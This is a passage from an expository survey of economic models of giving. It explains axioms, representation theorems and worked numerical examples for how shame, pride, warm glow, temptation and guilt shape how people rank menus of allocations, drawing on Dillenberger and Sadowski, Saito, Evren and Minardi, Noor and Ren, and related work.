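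A short lemma in their proof, which also matters for the model of shame, shows that every finite menu is exactly as good as some menu of at most two of its options. Each option x has a companion y that makes the pair {x,y} worst. Let {x*,y*} be the best of these worst pairs. Every pair that contains x* is at least as good as {x*,y*}, and the union of these pairs is the whole menu, so by set betweenness the menu is at least as good as {x*,y*}. Each option's worst pair is no better than {x*,y*}, and the union of these worst pairs is also the whole menu, so the menu is no better than {x*,y*}.

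The ranking of singletons then gives u, and the ranking of pairs gives v. If the person resists the tempting option in a pair, replacing that option with a slightly different one leaves their choice the same, so any change in the value of the pair measures the change in temptation.

### An unseen choice followed by a seen one

Dillenberger and Sadowski apply this method to a two-stage choice. A person first chooses a menu of allocations, and the recipient doesn't learn of this choice. The person then chooses an allocation from the menu, and the recipient knows which allocations were available. No time has to pass between the stages, since the only difference that matters is what the recipient can see.

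Dillenberger and Sadowski call the motive shame because it arises only when someone observes the choice. They follow the psychologist Arnold Buss, who treats shame as a public emotion and says guilt usually involves regret even in private. The recipient need not know who made the choice. The experimenter also sees it, but they don't count the experimenter as an observer, reasoning that the choice doesn't affect the experimenter.

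A singleton menu leaves the decision maker nothing to choose in front of the recipient, so it cannot cause shame. The ranking of singletons is therefore the decision maker's private ranking of allocations. Under the selfishness axiom in the 2009 version, {a} is better than {b} exactly when a pays the decision maker more. A decision maker who satisfies this axiom is indifferent between {(9,0)} and {(9,1)}, although the extra dollar for the recipient costs the decision maker nothing.

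The 2012 version relaxes this by letting the private ranking depend on both payoffs, so the person may still care about the recipient when nobody is watching. The axiom now requires only that the person's private ranking be more selfish than their norm. For instance, if they are privately indifferent between (8,2) and (7,7), their norm can't rank (8,2) above (7,7).

### Reading the norm from the ranking of menus

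The norm is the person's own ranking of allocations by how right it would be to choose each one. An experimenter can't observe it directly, and the person may not answer honestly when asked about it. Dillenberger and Sadowski infer it from how the person ranks menus, using an axiom called strong left betweenness, which has two parts.

The first part is the left half of set betweenness: if A is at least as good as B, then A is at least as good as A ∪ B. Extra options can cause shame but can't make any choice more pleasant. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) argues that full set betweenness excludes too many kinds of temptation, and Dillenberger and Sadowski take the weaker axiom from that paper.

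Under the second part, if A is strictly better than B, and adding B to some larger menu A ∪ C makes that menu strictly worse, then adding B to A alone must also make it strictly worse. For example, suppose a person strictly prefers {(10,0)} to {(5,5)}, and adding (5,5) to {(10,0), (8,2)} makes that menu strictly worse for them. Then they must also strictly prefer {(10,0)} to {(10,0), (5,5)}. So an option that causes shame when a moderately generous choice is available must also cause shame when that choice is not.

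An allocation b is then defined as better than a under the norm if some menu containing a becomes strictly worse when b is added. If an allocation already on the menu were at least as right as b, adding b would cause no new shame. A person who is worse off when (5,5) is added to {(10,0), (8,2)} therefore reveals that they consider (5,5) more right than both.

Three axioms then apply to the norm itself.

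- Ranking: the norm orders allocations consistently, and the order doesn't depend on the menu.
- Pareto: an allocation that gives one person more and the other no less is strictly better under the norm.
- Compensation: a large enough gain for one person can make up for any loss to the other.

The Pareto axiom separates this norm from inequity aversion. It requires (5,8) to be more right than (5,5), whereas anyone with a positive α in the Fehr–Schmidt function prefers (5,5). Even without envy (α = 0), the Fehr–Schmidt function can't serve as the norm, because a person who is behind is indifferent between the two allocations. A norm based only on the worst-off person's payoff fails for the same reason. The Charness–Rabin function satisfies the axiom as long as it puts some weight on the total payoff.

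Dillenberger and Sadowski acknowledge that the axiom excludes strict inequality aversion. They expect some people to object that (5,5) is fairer than (10,6), and reply that these people are imagining a third option, such as (8,8), which would make both allocations unfair. They think the objection disappears if (5,5) and (10,6) are truly the only options. This is plausible when the alternative to (5,5) is (10,6), but less so when it is (5,8), where the decision maker gains nothing and falls behind. Most people in the broad German sample that Fehr and Charness report on were inequality averse. They may still believe that choosing (5,8) would be right, since the test recorded their choices and not their norms, but the axiom makes a strong assumption in requiring everyone to believe this.

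The Pareto axiom also excludes purely selfish people. They feel no shame no matter what they turn down, so their ranking of menus would never reveal a norm.

### The representation theorem

According to Theorem 1, a continuous ranking of menus satisfies these axioms if and only if

U(A) = max [u(a) − g(a, max φ(b))]

represents it, where a and b range over the allocations in A. The function u represents the private ranking and φ the norm. The function g measures shame. It depends on the allocation the person chooses and on how right the best available allocation would have been. It is zero if the person chooses the best allocation under the norm, positive otherwise, and it never falls when the best allocation improves.

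The proof first derives set betweenness. Strong left betweenness is half of it, and the other half follows because the norm is a ranking. Suppose A is at least as good as B. If the best allocation under the norm in A ∪ B comes from B, then choosing from the union what one would have chosen from B causes no additional shame, so the union is at least as good as B. If it comes from A, the same reasoning shows that the union is at least as good as A, and therefore as B. By the lemma about pairs, every menu then reduces to a pair. The axioms on the norm ensure that one member of the pair can always be an allocation that is best under the norm, and that this allocation affects the menu's value only through its φ.

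A person can always avoid shame by choosing the best allocation under the norm. A menu is therefore never worth less than that allocation alone, and anyone who chooses a different allocation does so because they privately prefer it.

Because g can take many forms, the choice from a menu may depend on options that the person doesn't choose. Dillenberger and Sadowski give the familiar WARP violation as an example, in which adding (5,5) to {(10,0), (8,2)} moves the choice from (10,0) to (8,2). To see how this works, let u be twice the person's own payoff and let φ(a) = (a1 + 1)(a2 + 1). The norm then assigns 11 to (10,0), 27 to (8,2) and 36 to (5,5). Suppose shame is the squared difference between the best available φ and the chosen one, divided by 100. The value of each choice is:

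| Menu | (10,0) | (8,2) | (5,5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10,0) and (8,2) | 17.44 | 16 | not available |
| (10,0), (8,2) and (5,5) | 13.75 | 15.19 | 10 |

Nobody picks (5,5), but including it in the menu adds 3.69 to the shame of choosing (10,0) and only 0.81 to the shame of choosing (8,2), so the choice changes from (10,0) to (8,2). Dillenberger and Sadowski suggest that charities use this effect when they list suggested donations of $20, $50 and $100. The list can raise the average gift even if hardly anyone gives $100.

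### Why independence has to go

Gul and Pesendorfer's formula might serve as a model of shame, with the norm in place of the temptation, but Dillenberger and Sadowski don't use it because it depends on independence, which they consider inappropriate for a norm. Suppose a person thinks (9,1) and (1,9) are equally right. Under independence, a fair coin toss between the two is as right as either. But most people would say the coin toss is fairer, for the same reason that Machina's mother would rather toss a coin for the treat.

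Their other objection is that independence makes the choice from a menu follow one fixed ranking, which rules out the (5,5) effect. Gul and Pesendorfer give the example of a person whose susceptibility to temptation varies with what they choose. The person's ranking of menus satisfies set betweenness but violates independence, and they may choose x from one menu and y from another even though both menus contain both options. Dillenberger and Sadowski also question using lotteries at all, because this adds risk to a problem that has none just to make the mathematics work.

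In *Cold feet*, Epstein and Kopylov (2007) had already weakened independence for a different reason, to model people who lose confidence as the outcome approaches. Suppose someone can win $100 if a certain event happens, and calmly believes it is more likely than not. They prefer this bet to a fair coin toss for $100. But they know they will become pessimistic later and be tempted to switch to the coin toss, so they would rather commit to the bet now.

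Independence implies that the person still wants to commit after both options are mixed half and half with the opposite bet, which pays $100 if the event does not happen. But mixing the original bet with its opposite gives an even chance of $100 whether or not the event happens, so pessimism about the event can't make the mixture look worse, and the temptation to switch disappears. Epstein and Kopylov therefore assume independence only where pessimism can't cause such violations, for example when the person compares menus with a single option.

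To make up for the lost strength, they replace set betweenness with a stronger version. If B is worse than A and adding B to A does no harm, then adding B to any larger menu that contains A makes no difference. The second part of strong left betweenness is a one-sided form of this condition, requiring only that adding B to the larger menu does no harm. The two models still differ in the choices they allow. Epstein and Kopylov's pessimist maximises the same function whatever the menu and so never violates WARP, whereas someone who feels shame can.

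### Additive shame and the $10 game

Theorem 1 leaves g so general that it is hard to apply. Dillenberger and Sadowski's Theorem 2 narrows it down with two further axioms.

Under one of them, choosing an allocation that ranks higher under the norm causes less shame. Suppose a person is privately indifferent between two allocations and would choose either one over the same more virtuous option. They then prefer the menu with the allocation that ranks higher under the norm.

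The other axiom, consistency, is more technical. Suppose shame exactly offsets the private advantage of choosing a over a′ when the best option on the menu is b in the first case and b′ in the second, and also when b and b′ are replaced with d and d′. Then b and b′ differ by the same amount of shame as d and d′, and consistency requires this to hold for any other pair of choices too. The squared shame in the table above violates this requirement because raising the best available φ from 27 to 36 hurts someone who takes (10,0) much more than someone who takes (8,2).

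With these axioms the representation becomes

U(A) = max [u(a) + φ(a)] − max φ(b).

This is Gul and Pesendorfer's formula again, but without lotteries or independence. Shame is φ(b) − φ(a), where b is the best available allocation under the norm and a is the chosen one. The functions used above, u(a) = 2a1 and φ(a) = (a1 + 1)(a2 + 1), are a variant of the worked example in the 2009 version, where private utility is a1 and shame is half the difference between the products a1 × a2 of the best and the chosen allocation. In a dictator game with $10 in whole dollars, the best allocation under the norm is (5,5), where φ is 36.

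| Choice | Private utility | Norm φ | Shame | Utility minus shame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10,0) | 20 | 11 | 25 | −5 |
| (9,1) | 18 | 20 | 16 | 2 |
| (8,2) | 16 | 27 | 9 | 7 |
| (7,3) | 14 | 32 | 4 | 10 |
| (6,4) | 12 | 35 | 1 | 11 |
| (5,5) | 10 | 36 | 0 | 10 |

The dictator gives $4, which is never the unique best choice under the linear Fehr–Schmidt function, and the menu is worth 11. (In the 2009 example the dictator also gives $4, but the menu is worth half as much, 5.5.) The singleton {(9,0)}, where the dictator leaves the game with $9 and the recipient hears nothing, is worth 18. The dictator would leave for any amount above $5.50, even though they keep $6 if they stay. In private, the dictator places no value on the recipient's $4, and the remaining shame of keeping $6 lowers their utility by as much as losing 50 cents would.

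They would also rather have (6,4) imposed on them, which is worth 12, than choose it from the full menu.

The same numbers show that a person's ranking of menus can reveal which of two allocations their norm favors, even when both give them the same payoff. The menu {(6,4), (5,5)} is worth 11. If the experimenter adds (5,8), the highest φ on the menu rises to 54 and the person chooses (5,8), but the menu is now worth only 10. Since the menu already contained (5,5), this fall in value shows that they consider (5,8) more right than (5,5), as the Pareto axiom requires.

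Under additive shame the choice always maximises u + φ, so it satisfies WARP. An experimenter who sees only choices from menus would conclude that the person cares about the recipient. Dillenberger and Sadowski treat consistency as the test of whether shame can pass for altruism in these choices. If the axiom fails, shame can produce choice reversals that altruism can't explain. They don't claim that consistency is reasonable or realistic, so the convenient additive form has weaker support than the rest of the model.

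Dillenberger and Sadowski also apply the model to a trust game, in which one player decides whether to trust another, who can then cooperate or defect. In this example, the second player is the person from the table, and cooperating leads to (5,5) and defecting to (10,0), with the second player's payoff first. If the first player can see the choice, u + φ is 46 for cooperating and 31 for defecting, so the second player cooperates. If chance sometimes ruins cooperation, and the first player can't tell bad luck from defection, the shame may disappear and the second player may defect. A first player who knows this would trust the second only when the choice is visible. Under a preference over allocations alone, visibility would make no difference.

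### The norm as a bargaining solution

Theorem 3 describes the norm in more detail. It adds an axiom called independent fairness contributions, which requires that the value the norm assigns to raising one person's payoff not depend on the other person's payoff.

A norm that multiplies the two payoffs satisfies the axiom. For example, it ranks (4,3) and (2,6) equally, at 12, and (8,3), (4,6) and (2,12) equally, at 24. The axiom then requires it to rank (8,6) and (4,12) equally, which it does, at 48. A norm that gives double weight to the lower payoff violates the axiom. It ranks (4,3) and (2,6) equally, at 10, and (8,3), (4,6) and (2,10) equally, at 14, but (8,6) scores 20 and (4,10) only 18. So the axiom excludes a special concern for the worst-off, and with it every Charness–Rabin norm except the one that maximises the total payoff.

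Theorem 3 states that the norm satisfies all four axioms if and only if there are two increasing, unbounded functions v1 and v2 such that

φ(a) = v1(a1) × v2(a2)

represents it. The proof first shows that a sum of one function of each payoff can represent the norm, much as in Debreu's theorem, and then takes exponentials to turn the sum into a product. With only two payoffs, separability isn't enough to give the sum, so the new axiom has to do that work.

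John Nash's bargaining solution maximises the same product. In Nash's theory, two people divide something and get a fallback payoff if they fail to agree. The solution is the division with the largest product of their utility gains over the fallback. The person in the model therefore acts as if they had imagined negotiating with the recipient and felt ashamed of taking more than the negotiation would have given them.

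In the example, v1 and v2 are the payoffs plus one. They equal zero at a payoff of −1, so in the imagined negotiation each side loses a dollar if they don't agree. Adding the dollar also preserves the Pareto axiom when one payoff is zero. The plain product of the payoffs would be zero for both (10,0) and (9,0), although the axiom ranks (10,0) higher.

Dillenberger and Sadowski find this interpretation attractive because a person who wants to be fair has to compare how much money means to each side but has no way to do it. They cite Marco Mariotti, who supposes that a correct scale for comparing two people's utilities exists but that nobody knows it. Nash's solution is then the only criterion sure to satisfy both the Pareto principle and symmetry, whatever the scale is. They also cite the philosopher David Gauthier, who based morality on what people would agree to in bargaining. On this reading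 the dictator is ashamed of exploiting the stronger position, not of the payoffs themselves.

The theorem gives this story less support than it appears to. A norm that adds the two payoffs satisfies all four axioms, since a sum becomes a product if v1 and v2 are exponential functions. Under that norm every division of $10 is equally right, and the dictator keeps everything without shame. The axioms don't make the person favour equal splits, even with the further axiom that Dillenberger and Sadowski suggest for anonymous games, under which (a1, a2) and (a2, a1) are equally right. The bargaining story also requires v1 and v2 to resemble people's real utilities from money. Dillenberger and Sadowski admit that the story is more convincing when they do, but the theorem doesn't connect v1 to the private utility u.

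### Limits of the model

The ranking axiom and set betweenness together imply that only two options in any menu matter, the one the person chooses and the best one under the norm. The model doesn't fit someone who is more ashamed of keeping $10 when there were five decent alternatives than when there was one. Gul and Pesendorfer mention the same kind of exception for temptation, which may build up as options are added.

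Uncertainty about the norm causes a similar problem. A dictator may not know whether the recipient judges by equality or by total payoff. With {(10,0), (5,5)} or {(10,0), (4,12)}, they might keep the $10 and risk disapproval under one standard. If all three options are available, keeping the $10 falls short by both standards, so they may like this menu less than either of the smaller ones. That preference would violate set betweenness, which doesn't allow the union of two menus to be worse than both.

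The model also needs the person to believe that the recipient shares their norm, since they are ashamed of what the recipient will think. Dillenberger and Sadowski accept that the norm must then reflect a social one, although the theorems treat it as personal. They also note that their setup differs from the best-known exit experiment, where the recipients of dictators who left the game didn't know that another person was involved, let alone what the menu was. They wonder whether the results would change if recipients learned that somebody else had received $9.

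This model leaves out the starting allocation, so for a given menu it makes no difference whether the dictator begins with (10,0) and can give or begins with (5,5) and can take. Neilson (2009), in *A theory of kindness, reluctance, and shame for social preferences*, includes the starting allocation. He responds to experiments in which dictators take money from recipients when allowed to and many are reluctant to play. The first part of his model specifies what a person chooses, given the starting allocation and the menu. The second ranks pairs of a starting allocation and a menu, which determines which games the person is willing to play.

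Neilson uses these two parts to define kindness, reluctance and shame. He doesn't derive a utility function from axioms, though he did so for reference-dependent preferences in 2006. In a footnote to the first version of *Ashamed to be Selfish* (2008), Dillenberger and Sadowski describe his work as parallel to theirs, with a very similar notion of shame but different questions and methods. His framework can describe a person who keeps (5,5) when they start there but gives nothing when they start at (10,0). He doesn't specify which patterns of choice would refute it, whereas Dillenberger and Sadowski do this for their model with their axioms.

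## Ranking menus: pride, temptation and private guilt

In Dillenberger and Sadowski's model, an extra option can make a person ashamed but can never make them feel better about the same choice. Many givers don't fit this model. Some like being asked, because a gift feels better when they could have kept the money. Others would like to give but know they will keep the money once they have it. These people can be distinguished by how they rank menus, even when they give the same amount.

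### One formula for three motives

Saito (2015), in *Impure Altruism and Impure Selfishness*, combines pride, temptation and shame in one utility function for menus. As in the model of shame, a person chooses a menu unseen and then chooses from it in view of the recipient. With one recipient, a menu A is worth

V(A) = max [w u(x1) + u(x2) + πw(max u(y1) − u(x1)) − σ(max u(z2) − u(x2))],

where x is the allocation the person chooses, y and z range over the whole menu, and u is the utility of money. The first two terms are the private ranking, with a weight w > 0 on the person's own utility and a weight of 1 on the recipient's. The third term depends on how much the person gives up compared with the most selfish option. If π is positive they are proud of the sacrifice, and if π is negative the sacrifice costs self-control. The fourth term is shame, which is proportional to what the recipient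 misses compared with the most generous option. Saito requires π < 1 and σ ≥ 0.

Let u be linear and take the menu {(10,0), (6,4)}. The table shows what each menu is worth to three people.

| Person | {(10,0)} | {(6,4)} | {(10,0), (6,4)} | Choice from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashamed: w = 1.2, π = 0, σ = 0.5 | 12 | 11.2 | 11.2 | (6,4) |
| Proud: w = 1.2, π = 0.3, σ = 0 | 12 | 11.2 | 12.64 | (6,4) |
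| Tempted: w = 0.8, π = −0.5, σ = 0 | 8 | 8.8 | 8 | (10,0) |

The ashamed person, choosing in private, would keep everything. In public, keeping the $10 is worth only 12 − 0.5 × 4 = 10, so they give $4. They would accept any sum above $9.33 to avoid the public choice.

The proud person has the same private ranking and makes the same gift. But giving adds 0.3 × 1.2 × 4 = 1.44 in pride, so they prefer the menu to either option alone, which violates set betweenness.

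The tempted person wants to give and would do so in private. In public, giving takes 1.6 in self-control and is worth only 7.2, so they keep the money. They would prefer someone to remove the (10,0) option.

Rearranging the formula shows that the choice from a menu maximises (1 − π)w u(x1) + (1 + σ)u(x2), so a person is more generous in public than in private exactly when σ + π is positive. Saito calls this impure altruism and the opposite case impure selfishness. If the tempted person also has σ = 0.5, shame and temptation cancel out and they give $4 both in private and in public, so their gifts alone would make them look like a pure altruist with no mixed feelings. But the menu is worth only 7.2 to them, less than either option alone.

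### Seven axioms and three unique numbers

Saito's allocations give each person a lottery over prizes, and seven axioms on the ranking of menus are equivalent to the formula.

- Standard and independence: the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous and satisfies independence, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, and the person is not indifferent among all menus.
- Consistency: the person judges other people's lotteries by their own taste for risk.
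- Pareto: among singletons, an allocation that is better for the person and no worse for the others is better, and so is one that is better for the others and no worse for the person.
- Dominance: adding an option makes no difference if the menu already has one that is at least as good both for the person and for the others.
- Weak strategic rationality: if two menus share the same most selfish option and the same most generous option, their union is exactly as good as the better of them.
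- Shame of acting selfishly: if the person would choose p over an option q that is better for the others, adding q to {p} never makes the menu better.

Under weak strategic rationality, an unchosen option can matter only by being the most selfish or the most generous option on the menu.

The proof replaces each allocation with a pair of numbers, the person's own utility and the others' utility. Independence then makes the value of a menu a weighted sum of maxima, where each maximum is the highest value the menu offers under some way of weighing the two numbers. To find the weights, Saito builds a menu in which each option is the best under exactly one of these ways. Removing an option makes the menu worse exactly when its maximum has a positive weight. Dominance and weak strategic rationality eliminate all but three maxima: the best for the person, the best for the others, and one compromise.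 The shame axiom ensures that the best for the others never has a positive weight. Collecting terms gives

V(A) = max [(1 − π)w u(x1) + (1 + σ)u(x2)] + πw max u(y1) − σ max u(z2).

Under consistency, u is the same for everyone, so an experimenter can use the recipient's utility as a fixed unit for measuring everything else. Suppose again that u is linear. Someone who is privately indifferent between (5,0) and (0,6) has w = 1.2. If they like the menu {(10,1), (6,3)} as much as {(10,0)}, and would choose (10,1) from it, the presence of (6,3) hurts them as much as taking $1 from the recipient. The recipient misses out on $2, so σ = 0.5. The proud person in the table likes {(10,0), (6,4)} as much as {(7.20, 4)}. The chance to keep $4 more is worth $1.20 to them, so π = 0.3.

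Dillenberger and Sadowski's general formula has no such numbers, because one can rescale the norm and adjust the shame function to compensate. Saito gets unique numbers by using a rigid model. Choices from menus always satisfy WARP, the function cannot represent inequity aversion, and π shows only the net effect of pride and temptation. Shame also depends on the recipient's payoff alone, so only a dictator who gives everything away avoids it completely. With linear u, the ashamed person in the table would give away all $10 if they could divide it freely, because in public they put a weight of 1.2 on their own dollars and 1.5 on the recipient's. With concave u, they would give a moderate amount.

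### Which givers leave the game

Suppose u is the square root function, π = 0 and σ = 0.6. A dictator can divide $10 in view of the recipient or take $9 and leave unseen.

| w | Gift if they stay | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $3.90 | 6.20 | 6 | stays |
| 4 | $1.38 | 11.73 | 12 | leaves |
| 12 | $0.17 | 36.39 | 36 | stays |

Dictators with w = 2 stay because they want the recipient to have some money even when nobody is watching. Those with w = 12 stay because the tenth dollar is worth 12 × (√10 − 3), or about 1.95, to them, which is slightly more than the shame of keeping everything. That shame is 0.6 × √10, or about 1.90, however selfish the dictator is. Only dictators with intermediate values of w leave. If σ is below about 0.46, everybody stays.

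Saito proves this pattern for any concave u that starts at zero with an infinite slope. He uses it to explain experiments in which the smallest and largest givers stayed and those in between left. The explanation assumes that selfishness and sensitivity to shame are unrelated across people. Saito notes that the model would not fit if people who are more selfish felt less shame, and he leaves the actual relationship to future studies.

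### The freedom to be selfish

Evren and Minardi (2011), in *Warm-Glow Giving and Freedom to be Selfish*, study pride's close relative, warm glow, which is the pleasure of giving for its own sake. They argue that people value a generous act only if they do it freely. Someone who could not have kept the money has nothing to feel good about. Their utility function for menus is

V(A) = max U(x, max y1 − x1),

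where the second argument is the amount the person gives up by choosing x instead of the most selfish option. U never falls when this amount rises. Saito's model with σ = 0, linear u and positive π is a special case.

Apart from requiring the ranking to be complete and transitive, their main axioms are nearly the reverse of the axioms for shame. Enlarging the set of efficient options (those where no other option is better for one person without being worse for another) never makes a menu worse. If two menus have the same most selfish option, their union is exactly as good as one of them. Replacing the most selfish option with an even more selfish one never spoils the pleasure of giving.

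Since U need not be linear, adding the most selfish option to a menu can change what a person gives. Suppose U is 1.2x1 + x2 plus half the square root of the amount the person gives up relative to the most selfish option on the menu. From {(8,2), (6,4)} the person chooses (6,4), worth 11.91 against 11.60 for (8,2). If (10,0) joins the menu, choosing (8,2) also means giving up $2, so its value rises to 12.31, against 12.20 for (6,4) and 12 for (10,0). The person now gives $2 instead of $4, which violates WARP. The change is in the opposite direction from the example for shame, where adding the generous option (5,5) raised the gift.

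Evren and Minardi use menus to separate three kinds of giver. A person who enjoys giving prefers a menu that also includes selfish options. A pure altruist, who cares only about the final allocation, is indifferent to having those options. Someone who gives out of unpleasant duty prefers a menu without the generous options. The three also differ in how they are affected by a tax that exactly replaces a gift, leaving everyone with the same money as before. The altruist is as well off as before, the person who enjoyed giving is worse off, and the reluctant giver may be relieved.

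Fines on selfish behaviour also reduce warm glow, because they make the selfish option less attractive and the sacrifice smaller. *Warm-Glow Giving and Freedom to Be Selfish*, the version published in 2017, proposes this as an explanation for evidence that outside incentives can weaken people's own motives. In Saito's model a fine cannot stop anyone from giving, because each unit of utility it takes from the selfish option lowers the value of choosing that option by w and the value of giving by only πw, where π is below 1. Evren and Minardi let warm glow rise more steeply with the sacrifice, so a fine can reduce giving as well as the pleasure of it.

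### Government grants and private donations

Suppose the government taxes a donor $10 and passes the money to the charity they support. If the donor cares only about their own consumption and the charity's total income, they should reduce their gift by exactly $10, which restores the allocation they had chosen. Economists call this complete crowding out. The evidence Saito cites suggests that each dollar of grants crowds out at most about 50 cents of private giving. James Andreoni explained the gap in 1989 and 1990 with warm glow, the good feeling people get from giving but not from paying a tax.

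Saito derives a similar result from π and σ. In private, a donor first divides their income between savings, which they later consume unseen, and a budget for the public stage. In public, they pay the tax and divide the rest of the budget between consumption and a gift. Saito proves that, if w is at least 1 and u satisfies some curvature conditions, crowding out is partial when π is greater than σ. It is complete when π and σ are both zero.

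If the donor was already giving more than $10, the tax and the grant together don't change how the budget can be split between the donor and the charity. But the tax lowers the most the donor could have kept, so the same gift is a smaller sacrifice. An extra dollar in the public budget now adds more to the donor's pride, so the donor saves less and puts more into that budget, and some of the additional money goes to the charity.

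The effect can be small. With an income of $100, square-root utility, w = 2, π = 0.5, σ = 0, a weight of 0.9 on future utility and no tax, the donor brings $64.27 to the public stage and gives half of it, $32.14. With a $10 tax and grant, they bring $65.86 and the charity receives $32.93, of which $22.93 is their gift. The gift falls by $9.21, so crowding out is 92 percent. In this example pride explains why crowding out is incomplete, but it doesn't bring it close to one half.

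### Is selfishness a temptation?

In Saito's account, temptation requires money that is available now, whereas shame and pride require someone to watch. As evidence, Saito cites a 2011 experiment by Jawwad Noor and Linxia Ren, in which dictators gave an average of 65 percent of the money when everyone received payment a month later and 38 percent when everyone received it immediately. The tempted person in the table would behave like this if the delay removed the temptation and raised π from −0.5 to 0.

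Delay can increase giving for other reasons, though. In an experiment by Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021), all subjects decided immediately whether to give $5 to a charity, but half of them would pay a week later. Giving was 50 percent higher with the delay. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia argue that temptation cannot explain this result. In their model, part of the benefit of giving comes from the decision itself, through social expectations, so a donor can enjoy having said yes before paying anything. Noor and Ren's dictators may also have enjoyed their generosity a month before it cost them anything.

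Martinsson, Myrseth and Wollbrant (2012), in *Reconciling pro-social vs. selfish behavior*, measured people's general self-control and varied how likely those people were to notice a conflict between giving and keeping. When they were likely to notice it, people with more self-control gave more. This result fits the idea that selfishness is a temptation, but it is a correlation, and people with more self-control may also differ in what they want.

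### Feeling guilty about avoiding guilt

If selfishness is a temptation, then avoiding a request for money may be one too. In *Temptation and Guilt*, Noor and Ren (2022) consider someone who crosses the road to avoid a charity collector. In a model of shame, the person avoids shame by crossing, since no one sees it. Noor and Ren argue that the person should still feel guilty, because crossing violates the same standard as refusing to give.

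Noor and Ren also argue that people who avoid guilt cannot believe they are right to do so. Suppose someone sincerely thought it better to commit to a bad option than to face a menu with that option and a good one. They should then also think it better to commit to something slightly worse than the bad option than to face the menu, even though every option on the menu is better. Noor and Ren find this unreasonable and conclude that avoiding guilt is something people are tempted to do.

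Temptation already affects how someone ranks menus in the moment, so that ranking is unreliable evidence of what they think is right. Noor and Ren add an earlier stage, in which the person calmly ranks menus of menus. In the morning the person chooses which menus will be available on the street, on the street they choose one of those menus, and then they choose an allocation from it.

Let n measure how right an allocation is and t how tempting it is. Facing a menu, the person chooses the allocation with the highest n + t. The menu itself has two values:

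N(A) = max [n(x) + t(x)] − max t(y), what it is worth by the person's own standards,

T(A) = κ(max [n(x) + t(x)] − max n(y)), how tempting it is.

N is Gul and Pesendorfer's formula for temptation. T subtracts the value of the most virtuous option instead of the most tempting one, because guilt makes indulging less enjoyable. The number κ is positive, and it is below 1 if temptation is weaker from a distance. On the street, the person chooses the menu with the highest N + T.

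For example, let n be 8 for (6,4) and 3 for (10,0), let t be the person's own payoff, and let κ be 0.5.

| Where the person walks | Menu | N | T | N + T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the collector | {(10,0), (6,4)} | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Across the road | {(10,0)} | 3 | 5 | 8 |

If asked, this person would give $4, because n + t is 14 for (6,4) and 13 for (10,0). But they cross the road. Their guilt about crossing is the difference in N, which is 1. In the morning they would prefer a street they couldn't cross. It is worth 4 to them, while one with a crossing is worth only 8 − 5 = 3 because the crossing tempts them. If κ were 0.2, they would walk past the collector.

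Noor and Ren's theorem derives T from assumptions about how a person ranks menus of menus. The most important assumption is that removing options makes a menu more tempting only if the most virtuous option is among those removed.

The model changes what we can infer about welfare when people avoid requests to give. DellaVigna and colleagues ran a field experiment that let households opt out of visits from door-to-door fundraisers, and many did. The researchers concluded that the visits made donors worse off. According to Noor and Ren (2023), the visits may have helped people live up to their own standards. More generally, Noor and Ren suggest that people who act morally only when they have to may be tempted by selfishness rather than selfish at heart.

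The model has no separate parameter for guilt. Noor and Ren define one person as more guilt-prone than another if the first is less likely to be tempted by menus that involve guilt, and they prove that this is the same as having more self-control. A more guilt-prone person gives more often when asked, but has more reason to avoid being asked when they would not give.

The weak point is the calm first stage. If temptation and guilt affect every choice, an experimenter never observes a calm one. Noor and Ren propose approximating the calm stage with choices about menus increasingly far in the future, assuming that temptation fades faster than the person's standards do. Their payment-delay experiment used the same idea with a delay of one month. But if delay also lets people enjoy the decision early, as Andreoni and Serra-Garcia suggest, choices about the distant future will look more virtuous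 than the person's own standards.

One recent experiment supports the emphasis on private guilt. According to PsyPost's *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt not shame motivates generosity*, 60 percent of participants chose the generous option when they knew how their choice would affect the other person. In another version, the other participants learned of each decision with a pseudonym attached, which allowed for shame. The researchers attribute generosity to guilt rather than shame, but a pseudonym may hide people's identities enough to weaken shame.

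### What people compare themselves with

Saito's person compares themselves with the most selfish and the most generous options on the menu. Hashidate (2018), in *Social Image Concern and Reference Point Formation*, replaces each of these extremes with a reference point between the best and the worst. With Saito's letters, the formula becomes

V(A) = max [w u(x1) + u(x2) + πw(r1 − u(x1)) + σ(u(x2) − r2)],

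where r1 is a weighted average of the highest and lowest own utility on the menu, and r2 is a weighted average of the recipient's highest and lowest. Putting all the weight on the highest gives Saito's model.

With linear u, half the weight on each extreme and the menu {(10,0), (6,4)}, r1 is 8 and r2 is 2. The ashamed person, with w = 1.2 and σ = 0.5, still chooses (6,4). But giving $4 now exceeds the reference point, so the menu is worth 11.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 12.2, compared with 12 for {(10,0)}. The person no longer wants to avoid the choice, because the same gift feels like a good deed instead of an escape from shame.

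Hashidate also allows violations of WARP by letting π and σ vary with the reference points, and lets σ be negative. A person with negative σ enjoys leaving the recipient below the reference point, which Hashidate interprets as spite, and regrets giving more than the reference point. Names like "spite" are interpretations, because a ranking of menus reveals only the signs of the terms.

The axioms weaken independence, requiring it only for mixtures with singletons and for menus where one is at least as good as the other for both the person and the recipient. Hashidate takes the weights in the reference points from two further rankings of menus, one by own payoffs and one by the others' payoffs. As printed, these rankings compare two menus only if every payoff in one is at least as high as every payoff in the other, so they can't compare own payoffs of {10, 0} with {6}, although the formula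 requires that comparison. The definition of these rankings would have to change for the theorem to give its stated result.

Hashidate treats inequity aversion separately, replacing the Pareto axiom and adding strategic rationality to get a model with envy and guilt in which unchosen options don't matter. The published version, Hashidate (2020), also identifies a condition under which concern for one's image sustains cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

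People may compare themselves with what others do rather than with the extremes of the menu. In *Norms and Emotions* (Saruya and Yagasaki, 2025), the reference point is the option that the person believes is most common. The person feels shame if their choice is less admirable than this option and pride if it is more admirable. Their beliefs about what is common and what is admirable can both be wrong.

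Suppose a person values not donating at 6 and donating at 0 in private. Donating is 10 points more admirable, and pride counts half as much as shame. If the person believes that others don't donate, donating is worth only 5 in pride, so they don't donate. The menu is worth 6, and they don't mind being asked. If they learn that most others do donate, not donating is worth 6 − 10 = −4 and donating is worth 0, so they donate. But the menu is now worth 0, and they would rather not be asked. Learning that others are generous therefore raises donations among people who already face the request and leads people who can still avoid it to do so. Saruya and Yagasaki cite a laboratory experiment by Klinowski that found both effects.

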